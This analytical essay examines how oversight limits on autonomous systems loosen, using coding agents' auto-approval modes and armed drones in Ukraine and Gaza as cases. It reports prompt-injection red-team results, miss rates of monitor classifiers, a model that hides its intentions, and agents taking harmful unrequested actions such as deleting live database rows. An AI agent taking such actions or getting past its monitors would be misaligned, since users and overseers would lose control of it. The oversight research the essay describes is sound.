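Anthropic published its first large data set on the shift to automatic approval in February 2026, when Manual mode was still Claude Code's default. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build on its models. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full auto-approve, with no manual approval, in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent.

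Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as trust steadily accumulating, but the rise may partly reflect which users reach 750 sessions. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them 152 days later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged at least about five a day. Such heavy users may have been inclined to skip prompts from the start. Following the same people over time would show how much of the rise comes from growing trust.

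Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, or from in the loop to on the loop. That is plausible, but it is less reassuring because most interruptions seem to be about getting the work done. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction, at 32 per cent, followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive, at 17 per cent. Other users had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. Some of the corrections may have stopped something harmful, but a user who is watching can hardly stop a deletion that takes a fraction of a second.

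The longest runs also grew. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout, but the turn at the 99.9th percentile, longer than all but one in a thousand, went from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. It didn't jump when new models came out, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic suggests that users were also building trust and setting bigger tasks, and that the product was improving. The length of these turns fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* also used Claude Code data, but from the software analytics company's own customers, and found that the top 0.1 per cent of agents ran for more than an hour.

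Anthropic's August article also reports the settings that users chose. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43 per cent had rules for whole programming languages, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. If both shares are of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who had written a rule had written a very broad one. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

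OpenAI saw the same habits among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that restrictions drove users to turn on Full Access, write overly broad rules, or approve commands they didn't fully understand, and that a sizable minority of staff had allowed every command that begins with "python". This is the kind of drift Rasmussen described, since the declared envelope still called for a person to approve each action but in a large share of sessions nobody did.

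### Does anyone read the prompts?

Users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to the August article, up from the 93 per cent Anthropic reported in March. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention to what they approve. By comparison, it reports that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval.

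The 97 per cent approval rate is weak evidence that people approve requests without reading them. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfectly attentive reviewer approves 97. OpenAI's Auto-review approves about 99 per cent of the requests it receives, which OpenAI reports as a sign of usability. People also have more reasons to reject plans, because plans are a matter of taste. Testing whether people read the requests requires inserting one that a reader would refuse.

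Anthropic tested whether people would approve a dangerous command, using 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a specially built test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

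Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command they were shown. Auto mode blocked 937 (89 per cent) of the same commands. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people blocked six that auto mode had let through, so both stopped 137 and 110 got past both. Adding these testers as a second check behind auto mode would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. They were less effective on the commands where a backup would have been useful, refusing only 5 per cent of those that auto mode missed, compared with about 15 per cent of those it blocked.

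The share of dangerous commands that people blocked also fell, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. That fits approval fatigue very well. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve commands from the start.

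The artificial task could have affected the results. The testers were not risking their own code or customers' data, which would make them careless, although people are usually more careful when they know they are being evaluated. The planted command presumably had little to do with what the tester had asked for, which probably made it easier to catch for a classifier that compares actions with the user's requests. The 17 per cent miss rate from March came from a harder test than the trial's 11 per cent, because it was measured on actions that agents had really attempted while pursuing their users' goals.

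Even so, the gap is very large. Auto mode also lets agents run for longer, which gives them more chances to do damage. Let *h* be the share of dangerous commands that a person catches, *a* the share that the classifier catches, and *k* the factor by which dangerous attempts multiply because the agent does more. Auto mode lets fewer dangerous commands through if *k*(1 − *a*) is less than 1 − *h*. With the trial's numbers, auto mode does worse only if *k* reaches nearly eight, or about five with the miss rate from March. For a developer who catches half of dangerous commands, the break-even *k* is 4.5 with the trial's *a*. A developer who catches 95 per cent is better off with the prompts even if the agent does no extra work. Anthropic acknowledged this in March, writing that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

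### Real sessions and staged attacks

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. An AI model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 or above includes deleting rows from a live database. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3 per cent of the manually approved ones and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode ones contained a harmful action at that level that the user hadn't explicitly asked for.

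This is weaker evidence than the trial. Sessions weren't randomly assigned to modes. Auto mode was still optional in those months, so its users had chosen it and may have differed from others in skill or in the work they did. The model that graded the harm may have made mistakes, and Anthropic doesn't report checking the model's grades against human ones. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't publish how often sessions in each mode were flagged. Suppose monitoring flagged one in 100 manual sessions and three in 100 auto mode sessions. Then auto mode would have the higher rate of serious harm across all sessions, at 0.072 per cent compared with 0.063 per cent under manual approval.

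Two outside firms tested the system by attacking it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks that Apollo had shared, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent across those attacks and a second set that Anthropic never had access to. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. It made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 0.4 per cent on the success rate for each model. However, the attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each, so if repeats of the same scenario mostly gave the same result, the upper bound is closer to 4 per cent.

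With the permission checks bypassed, only 0.09 per cent of attempts against Anthropic's latest models succeeded. Almost all of the resistance came from the models, so the test gives little evidence of what the classifier added. The test also did not include people approving prompts by hand, which is what auto mode replaced.

Simon Willison, a developer who writes about AI security, distrusts classifiers and other AI-based protection against prompt injection because they can give different answers to the same question. He prefers a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter that discusses his objection, favors using both AI checks and a sandbox, but accepts that for many users the realistic alternative to auto mode was no check at all. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledge that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that it can't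 protect against a model that hides its intentions.

### Creep or repair

This history can be read as a case of what Vaughan called the normalization of deviance, in which practice loosened first and the default followed. Users stopped reading prompts, wrote broad rules and bypassed the checks, and Anthropic then made a version of that behaviour official. Its standard of comparison also changed. In March it compared auto mode with careful review and with no checks, and recommended it mainly to people who had been running without any. By August it was asking whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts.

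OpenAI used similar reasoning. Trębacz and colleagues write that most desktop Codex use inside OpenAI, measured in tokens (the units of text that a model processes), came from Auto-review, and that its growing share gave them more confidence in offering it widely. A growing share of use shows that colleagues find a mode convenient, but it doesn't measure how much damage the mode lets through.

Anthropic's change can also be seen as replacing a failed check with a better one, whereas NASA kept flying with O-rings that didn't work as designed. Anthropic tested the human approval step, found that it caught about one dangerous command in seven, and introduced a classifier that caught eight in nine. For users with broad allow-rules, the change narrows the envelope, because auto mode sets aside rules that would let arbitrary code run and sends those commands to the classifier. The classifier is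 also designed never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks entirely. Since mid-May, about one in ten of its sessions has included a block.

The second account seems closer to the truth for the typical Claude Code user, mainly because of the trial. Someone with authority made the decision openly, after tests, and a user can go back to prompts with a keystroke. But Vonk (2026) points out in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that the default applies to everyone who never thought about it. Users who had made bypassing permission prompts their default keep that setting unless they accept a one-time offer to switch. So the people whom auto mode would help most can stay as they were, while Anthropic automatically moved the careful reviewers who had left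 the settings alone. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Two other changes came with auto mode or after it, and the trial covers neither. First, auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. In February Anthropic had called such stops an important kind of oversight, and it had found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Second, the classifier's rules have changed. In March they blocked an agent from uploading directly to the main branch, the shared version of a project that everyone else builds on, and allowed uploads only to the session's own working branch. The current documentation lists uploads to any branch of the working repository, including main, as allowed by default unless the branch's name marks it as one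 from which software goes live. The list of blocked actions has grown a great deal in the same period, so the overall direction isn't obvious, and a team can still protect its main branch on the server. But an auditor who asked only whether auto mode was on would miss a small loosening like this.

### Money and rivals

Anthropic had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users shipped about 25 per cent more pull requests (finished code changes submitted for review). These users were not randomly assigned either, and keen developers may both adopt new modes and ship more, so the true effect could be much smaller. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a companion piece on Anthropic's site, says that human oversight "becomes the bottleneck" once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers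 for the classifier's extra computing and now pays for it itself. This doesn't make the trial's numbers wrong, but Anthropic ran the trial, chose the dangerous commands, published the result and stood to gain from a result that favoured auto mode. No independent group appears to have repeated the trial.

There is little evidence that competition drove the change. In its announcements, Anthropic gives approval fatigue, bypassed checks and long tasks as its reasons, and no competitors. It was watching Codex, though, since its August article compares its own prompt-injection results favourably with Codex's. The dates suggest that the companies worked in parallel rather than one copying the other. Auto mode appeared on 24 March and OpenAI (2026) announced Auto-review on 23 April, but OpenAI had evaluated its reviewer on internal traffic from March. Daniel Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI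 v0.147.0* that the Codex option to hand approvals to Auto-review came out on 7 August, the day Anthropic announced its new default. Neither company could have prepared its release in a day.

Both firms had the same kind of customer with the same complaint, which would explain why they released similar products even if they weren't competing. Their own staff had also used automatic approval before customers did. The creator of Claude Code said in August that his team had long used only auto mode and couldn't imagine going back to manual approval, Wallstreetcn reported. Competition may also have been a motive, since Codex already ran routine commands without a prompt by default when Claude Code didn't, and a developer trying both would have noticed. Neither company has said that this affected its decision.

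### Beyond code

The October announcement extends the default to most Claude apps, whose users may never have seen a shell command. Anthropic says that it used its findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but also that the data in the August article is specific to Claude Code. The figures given above (89 per cent, 6.3 against 2.4, and the break-even calculations) all come from coding. Anthropic extended the default to the apps deliberately, but its published evidence doesn't cover the new conditions, so by the definition used here the October step looks more like envelope creep than the August one.

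The gap matters because mistakes in code are easier to catch and undo. In February Anthropic noted that software is unusually easy to supervise, since people can test, compare and review the results before releasing them. A developer can usually restore a file that an agent wrecks, but an office worker can't take back the wrong attachment once an agent has sent it to a customer.

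## Mission need: armed drones in Ukraine and strike limits in Gaza

A Ukrainian drone crew has a more pressing reason to loosen limits on autonomy than a developer tired of permission prompts. If the crew's video cuts out two hundred metres short of a Russian tank, they lose the drone and the tank survives. Thomas (2026) reports in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, puts drones' share of battlefield strikes at over 95 per cent. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, published by the Australian Army's research centre, instead gives their share of battlefield casualties, at about 80 per cent. By either measure, Ukraine depends heavily on its drones hitting their targets.

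Jamming is a large part of why they miss, and it has produced an argument for letting drones attack on their own:

1. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot.
2. Without the link, no person can confirm the target.
3. A drone that may not attack without confirmation therefore fails.
4. So the rule that requires confirmation must go.

Confidence in the software plays little part in this. A crew can doubt the software and still accept each looser limit if the drone would otherwise be lost. In Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Gerald Mako similarly warns that commanders may come to see removing the person as a practical necessity and not wait for approval from above.

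Ukraine and Russia went through several stages between jamming and the end of confirmation, which the argument omits. Most of the measured gain came before the last stage.

### Terminal guidance

Early in the full-scale war, pilots wearing video goggles flew small attack drones by hand all the way to the target. Jammers fill a drone's frequencies with noise that blocks commands or video, so crews moved to other frequencies. In 2023 most of these drones used two bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they were spread from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and Molloy found that jammers along the front could not cover the whole range.

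Even so, most hand-flown drones missed. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers, puts their success rate at around 10 to 20 per cent. At that rate, a crew needs five to ten drones per hit on average, and CSIS gives a figure of eight or nine.

The radio link tends to be worst near the target, where the drone is low, far from its pilot and often close to the jammer. Terminal guidance steers the drone over that last stretch. The pilot flies until the target appears on the screen, then marks it, and the software stores the image inside the marked area. In each new video frame, the software looks for the best match near the last position, measures how far off course the drone is, and steers to correct it. Because the camera and computer are both on board, this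 continues when the link fails.

Older tracking software follows a patch of pixels, much as a camera's autofocus does, and can lose a truck that drives into shadow, according to The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. Newer modules try to recognise the object as a truck and pick it up again on the other side. Both need a decent image. A drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press, for *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, that detection gets much less reliable when the target is only a few pixels wide.

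CSIS reports that drones with autonomous navigation, including on the final approach, succeed around 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law sells guidance modules, claims that one brigade's success rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent, but this figure is preliminary. CSIS's own figures presumably also come partly from manufacturers. CSIS notes that these drones hit within a "reasonable radius", which is less precise than hitting a chosen point on a tank.

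Azhnyuk's module would save money even if the hit rate rose by less than that. Suppose a drone costs 400 dollars and hits 20 per cent of the time, so that each hit costs 2,000 dollars on average. The module adds roughly 70 dollars per drone. At an 80 per cent hit rate, each hit would then cost about 590 dollars, and the module would lower the cost per hit at any hit rate above 23.5 per cent.

Yet in 2024 many crews gave the technology up. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reports that Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the drone software firm Twist Robotics, dates the first large-scale use of AI-guided drones to March 2024 and the collapse of interest to June. A company had sold cheap kits without training, the kits worked badly, and the soldiers buying them stopped. Heorhii Volkov, a drone unit commander, said that trees confused the software and that it could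 mistake a shiny puddle for a vehicle. Mission need led crews to fit the kits within weeks, but not to keep using them after seeing them miss.

Better modules have since brought the technology back. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. McAuliffe reports in *Lethal algorithms* that a Ukrainian drone lost its link in November 2025 but still struck a Russian tank that a person had chosen. In an October 2026 interview with the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, Maksym Savanevskyi cited figures from Brave1, the government's defence technology accelerator, showing that use of drones with autonomy had grown tenfold in six months. Those figures may include any level of autonomy, from navigation upwards.

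With terminal guidance, a person still chooses the particular tank to strike, but more time can now pass between that choice and the strike. CSIS reports that the range at which the software can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in good conditions. At 20 metres a second, a drone covers those distances in 15, 50 and 100 seconds. If the link fails just after the pilot marks the target, nobody can call off the attack in that time. Little usually changes in 15 seconds, but in 100 a truck can reach a village. The rule that a person must choose the target allows an attack from any of these distances, so better software has widened the envelope without any change to the rule.

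### Drones that pick their own targets

At the next stage, the crew no longer chooses a particular target. It loads images of the terrain and a list of object types, such as tanks or fuel tanks. The drone navigates by comparing the camera picture with the stored images. Over the search area, the software scores objects in the camera picture against the list, and the drone attacks when a score exceeds a set threshold. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes a halfway version, in which an operator guides the drone to the target's area and the drone looks for the target by itself if the link then fails.

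Russia appears to have gone furthest with this in regular combat. Its V2U drone has been in use since February 2025. Ukraine's military intelligence took one apart and found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer whose cheapest versions cost $249, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. McAuliffe reports that versions from late 2025 carried no communications hardware, so no one could confirm anything in flight.

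Ukraine reportedly shot down a Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone, that used machine vision built on the Jetson Orin. The presence of machine vision does not settle whether the drone or its operator chose the target. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine reportedly shoots down Russia’s new AI-powered Shahed-136 drone* quotes analysts who compare the system to a missile's seeker, which guides the weapon in the final stage of its flight. Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at the Institute for the Study of War, told Euromaidan Press in 2026 that Russian operators still had to choose the target, which the drone then pursued. However, Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field testing deadly next gen AI drone* quotes a Ukrainian general who calls the MS001, an upgraded Shahed, a "digital predator" that finds targets by itself. He was also complaining about slow Ukrainian procurement, so he had a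 reason to make the threat sound large.

The best-documented case is a strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Russian operators sent a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, towards a petrol station. According to The San Juan Daily Star, the drone was to choose its exact aim point there, most likely propane tanks, which its software had been trained to recognise. On the way, it failed to clear a block of flats and hit a wall, and the explosion killed three people, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting.

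The evidence is fairly good by the standards of this war. The drones in the group emitted no radio signals, and investigators could read the terrain images and the list of target types on the recovered modules because they were not encrypted. New York Times reporters photographed the computers in two similar drones. But Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three does not appear in the Times's article, and nearly all of the account comes from Ukrainian officials.

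McAuliffe calls the drone partially autonomous because people picked the petrol station. That seems the better description, since the software chose among objects at a civilian site that a human had already decided to attack. The drone never reached those objects, and the deaths came from bad flying. A pilot with a working video link might have steered around the building or pulled away, so the missing link mattered, but letting the software choose the propane tank probably didn't cause any of the deaths.

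Fedorov said that in 2026 Ukraine also tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. According to McAuliffe, the drone is not in mass production.

### "Terminator mode"

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* made public the claim that fully autonomous drones had already killed soldiers. Alexander Kokhanovskyy made the claim at a press event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* describes him as a professional gamer and games entrepreneur who now has a drone company.

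In his account, a Ukrainian unit sent ten quadcopters towards Russian lines about two years earlier. They flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which the onboard software searched a set area and attacked whatever it recognised. The unit had no video and no way to intervene. Piloted drones sent in afterwards found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", he said.

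The Ukrainian site Glavnoe reports that he said he was not there. No video of the attack exists, and the finding that the drones killed the soldiers rests on what the cameras on the piloted drones showed later. This was one of the most heavily shelled parts of the front, where a dead soldier beside a wrecked truck was a common sight. Pictures of the same ground from just before the launch would help a great deal in showing whether the bodies were already there, but none have been published. At most three hits were reported from the ten drones, so at least seven are unaccounted for. They may have crashed, found nothing, or hit something that nobody checked.

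Accounts differ on where the test took place. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) puts it near Bakhmut, while Mako, writing in the same journal two months later, puts it near Chasiv Yar. Other outlets name both. The towns are close together, so this may only be loose wording. The timing is harder to explain, because some reports place the test during a Ukrainian counter-offensive, but in mid-2024 Russia was attacking at Chasiv Yar. Kokhanovskyy may have meant a local counter-attack, or the date may be wrong.

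McAuliffe notes that the drones reportedly flew a pre-programmed mission, and wonders whether they really selected targets independently. A drone that flies to a set point and dives at the first warm shape is autonomous only in a fairly limited sense, though it is still dangerous to anyone nearby.

Kyiv has not confirmed the test. In August 2026 UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* called Kokhanovskyy's statements the only evidence that soldiers had died this way. He said nobody had expanded the use of the technology. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that his company has not repeated the trial. It is not known whether the army or another firm has repeated it. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, a drone officer who was not involved in the test, told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator in the loop.

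Kokhanovskyy also wants the rules loosened and has an interceptor system to sell, so a story about successful autonomous drones helps him, as does a more modest one. It seems likely that some such test took place, since the technology for a crude version existed in 2024 and he gained little by admitting that it went no further. The reported deaths are plausible but unproven. The story is no evidence that the drones could tell soldiers from anyone else, because by his account they were instructed to attack everything they found.

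### What Ukraine's rule forbids

Kokhanovskyy said a Ministry of Defence ban stopped the project, the Ukrainian outlet Glavcom reports. News reports describe the ban inconsistently. Mako writes that Ukraine prohibits AI "during the final stage of target interception". Read literally, that would outlaw terminal guidance, which the ministry buys and which Polozhukhno described as helping his operators over the last metres. The ban must therefore concern the decision to attack rather than the steering. Glavcom reports that the government requires a person to identify and confirm the target and allows AI in earlier stages, which fits this reading better.

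Reports also disagree about which targets the ban covers. dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* says it applies to AI in the last stage of attacks on enemy personnel, and mentions 2023 reports of Ukrainian drones finding and attacking vehicles unaided. UNITED24 Media describes a general ban on fully autonomous operation. If the ban protects only people, the fuel tanks and equipment in the Crimea test would fall outside it, although a fuel depot usually has people in it. If the ban is general, the test either had an exception or broke the ban.

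UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine has no official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons, and CSIS found no legal or policy definition of autonomy there. Ukraine's declared limit therefore depends on a term with no agreed meaning, so an officer could greatly expand the use of autonomy in practice without technically breaking the limit.

Officials have been preparing people for looser limits. Participants at the June press event said the government was talking with defence companies about easing the restriction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Fedorov had earlier called full autonomy the next step in the war but said it would take years. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, the former commander-in-chief, predicted that by 2027 people would be fully or partly out of decisions about which targets to attack. Robert Brovdi, who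 commands Ukraine's drone forces, told a British newspaper that humanity was "losing control" of AI in war, TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty* reports. His branch has still adopted more automation.

### Does jamming force the choice?

The argument that drones need autonomy starts from the fact that jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone. But a drone that trails a hair-thin optical fibre has no radio link to jam, so the pilot keeps a clear picture and can confirm the target or break off until the moment of impact. Russia began fielding such drones by 2024 and later used them to retake most of the ground Ukraine held in the Kursk region. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that fibre proved far more effective than AI targeting, which often failed in unusual situations. Some Ukrainian crews preferred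 fibre for the same reason.

The fibre spool adds weight, the cable can snag, and a cable is impractical for a 150-kilometre strike on a command post. The claim about jamming is therefore true for long-range drones and some short-range ones, but false for much of the fighting at the front.

With terminal guidance, the pilot confirms the target before losing the link, so the next claim, that no one can confirm a target without a link, is mistaken. People cite the rise in hit rates from 10 or 20 per cent to 70 or 80 in support of autonomy, but crews achieved it while still choosing the targets. Removing confirmation can add, at most, the attacks in which no one ever sees the target. Nobody has published a figure for those attacks, which are the only ones relevant to the case for removing confirmation.

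Attacks without confirmation also do harm that the argument leaves out. Suppose a share *r* of the vehicles that the software attacks are friendly or civilian, and that hitting one of those does *k* times as much harm as hitting an enemy vehicle does good. Letting the software attack does more good than harm only if (1 − *r*) is greater than *r* × *k*, or *k* < (1 − *r*)/*r*. This means *k* must be below 4 if a fifth of the attacked vehicles are friendly or civilian, and below 99 if one in a hundred is. This calculation is purely military, since the law forbids attacking civilians whatever the military benefit.

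It is hard to say what *r* would be. The German founder of Lancelot Systems, which works with Ukraine, says his model identifies Russian targets with over 80 per cent certainty. That figure seems to be the model's own confidence score, which may be far from its actual accuracy. Bondar told The Kyiv Independent that the systems could tell a tank from a person, but could not tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces said in 2026 that AI-assisted drones regularly missed tanks that human pilots could see.

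Savanevskyi is more optimistic. He says that if ten vehicles stand in a field and nine are dummies, an operator is in the same position as the software, and good detection systems do much better than people. He adds that decoys work only until somebody retrains the model. He may be right about dummies, because hitting one wastes little more than a drone. His example doesn't cover the harder case, in which one of the ten vehicles belongs to a neighbouring brigade that took a wrong turn, and an operator can check by calling that brigade.

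The value of *r* depends heavily on where the drone is. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs a Ukrainian organisation that trains drone crews, told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting worked best at 40 to 120 kilometres, against fixed targets such as radars and air defences, where there was less risk of friendly fire. Crews generally avoided it at the front line. The Kyiv Independent wrote that there was no chance Ukraine would soon let drones on the longest strikes choose their own targets, because those drones spend too much time over Russian cities. A rule that followed this sensible pattern would allow more autonomy in some areas and none in others.

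Ukraine's limited manpower is a better argument for necessity than jamming. Russia has roughly three times as many people to draw on and deliberately hunts drone pilots, and a pilot struggles to run more than five drones at a time. Azhnyuk hopes that full autonomy could multiply the force a hundredfold. Optical fibre doesn't ease the manpower problem, because each fibre-optic drone still needs a pilot.

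Even here, much of the saving in staff is possible with a person still giving the final order. Kokhanovskyy's company is building ALITA, a battery of 64 interceptor drones that launch by themselves when they detect an incoming drone. Two people would run it, cutting staff by 70 to 80 per cent, according to RBC-Ukraine, and an operator would still have to order each strike. In a large raid, each of the two might have to approve dozens of strikes within minutes, and the coding trial gives some idea of how carefully people do that. But a hurried approval is less dangerous here than over a village, because far fewer civilians are in the sky during a Shahed raid.

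### Rules or hardware

Kokhanovskyy says Ukraine's ban keeps drones from attacking without confirmation. If he is right, lifting it would change the war quickly. Most other people who build these systems blame the technology, in which case the ban has hardly been tested. CSIS wrote that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield mainly because AI was not good enough. Azhnyuk said that one-off demonstrations of full autonomy were already feasible, but that mass deployment was nowhere in sight. A ten-inch drone can't carry much of a computer, and every gram of electronics reduces its range or the explosive it can carry.

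Russia offers a rough comparison. It shows little sign of holding back out of concern for confirmation, and Savanevskyi expects it to ignore any general agreement. If the ban were the main obstacle for Ukraine, Russia should by now be using self-targeting drones in large numbers. As of October 2026, he thought it was still hard to speak of mass use by Russia, though Ukrainians were finding a new Russian test system every two or three weeks. This suggests that hardware was the tighter limit for both armies through most of 2025 and 2026.

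It also means the ban has so far stopped Ukrainian commanders from making few strikes, but it will stop more once Russia scales up. The Zaporizhzhia drone ran on a computer that students buy, and Savanevskyi expects Russia to scale up very fast once it has something stable. Loosening the ban responsibly would require measured values of *r*, from the calculation above, for each kind of terrain. The 2024 test produced none, and if the Crimea test did, nobody has published them.

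### Israel's limits on civilian deaths

Mission need can also loosen a limit when a person approves every strike. In Israel's bombing of Gaza after 7 October 2023, software proposed many of the targets but people approved the strikes, so this is not a case of autonomous weapons. Israel loosened its limits on how many civilian deaths officers could accept in one strike or in one day.

The New York Times gave the fullest account of how Israel loosened its strike limits in Gaza in December 2024, based on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It reported that in earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They could sometimes risk up to five deaths, and rarely ten or more. On 7 October, within hours of Hamas's attack, the high command let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians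 in each strike, against a wide range of targets that included ordinary fighters. The army would previously have tried to hit a fighter when he was alone, but could now strike him at home with his family. Commanders also approved strikes on a few senior Hamas leaders that they knew would endanger more than 100 people.

A daily limit lasted even less time. An order of 8 October allowed strikes to endanger 500 civilians a day in total, and the army dropped that cap two days later. The cap was tighter than the limit on each strike, since 25 strikes with 20 expected deaths each would use it up. Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks, or about 600 a day. A limit on each strike does not cap the total across all strikes.

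The numbers also depended on how officers estimated who was in a building. The Times reported that the army often used a crude model based on phone activity in the wider neighbourhood, whereas in earlier wars it had watched the building itself for longer. An estimate of eight would permit a strike under a limit of 20 even if the true number were 30. The envelope in practice was therefore probably wider than the declared one, even when officers followed every order.

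Human approval of targets also became less thorough. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported in April 2024, citing anonymous intelligence officers, that some of them spent about 20 seconds reviewing a target proposed by a program. The army disputed the magazine's account. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is an illusion, because the operator is nearly always under pressure to defer to the machine. That seems about right for an officer with 20 seconds and a long list of targets, but it is too broad, since a pilot watching a tank through a fibre-optic link is under no such pressure.

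Israel's military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said that its forces followed the law throughout. A senior officer told the Times that commanders believed the country faced an existential threat. Like the argument about jamming, this reasoning holds that the old limit must go because it blocks necessary strikes. It also has the same gap. Even if the danger on 7 October was as great as commanders thought, that does not show that bombing a low-ranking fighter at home would reduce it, or that it justified a limit of 20 civilians. In November, under international criticism, the army halved the limit to ten for strikes on low-ranking fighters who posed no immediate threat, which was still more than officers could usually risk before the war.

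The change in Gaza was hardly gradual, so "creep" fits it poorly. Senior people approved it in writing, but had no time to gather evidence about the new limit's effects. Ukraine has faced a larger invasion for much longer, yet it still requires a person to confirm the target, at least on paper. The most likely reason for the difference is that Ukrainian crews could follow their rule and still get most of the hits by using a fibre or a tracking module. Israeli officers had no such substitute, because the limit of five ruled out the strikes they wanted to make that night.

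## Rivalry: when competitors' speed makes limits costly

Suppose Russia accepts no limit on drones that pick their own targets, as Savanevskyi expects, and Ukraine keeps its rule on confirming strikes. Russia could then attack in places where Ukrainian drones lose their link, and would need fewer pilots. Ukrainian officers might decide they have to drop the rule, even if they would rather both armies had one. Russian officers who foresaw that would have a reason to deploy such drones sooner.

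A limit that is a small burden while both sides keep it becomes a large one once one side drops it. For example, a software company whose agent keeps stopping to ask permission may feel pressure to loosen that limit if a competitor sells an agent that works through the night. Rivalry differs from confidence because it can loosen a limit even if nobody involved believes the looser limit is safe. It also differs from mission need, which can loosen a limit even if the enemy never changes its own, because the pressure of rivalry comes from what the other side does or may do.

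### The security dilemma

The argument comes from the study of armaments. Its best-known version is by the political scientist Robert Jervis, who observed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy strong enough to do that could also raid any other country's coast or cut off its trade, whatever the British intended.

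Jervis compared the problem to Rousseau's Stag Hunt. Hunters can trap a stag if everyone stays at his post. If one man runs after a rabbit, he eats rabbit and the others get nothing. Everyone prefers stag, yet each may chase a rabbit because he suspects somebody else is about to. The Prisoner's Dilemma is harsher, because in a single round each player does better by defecting whatever the other does.

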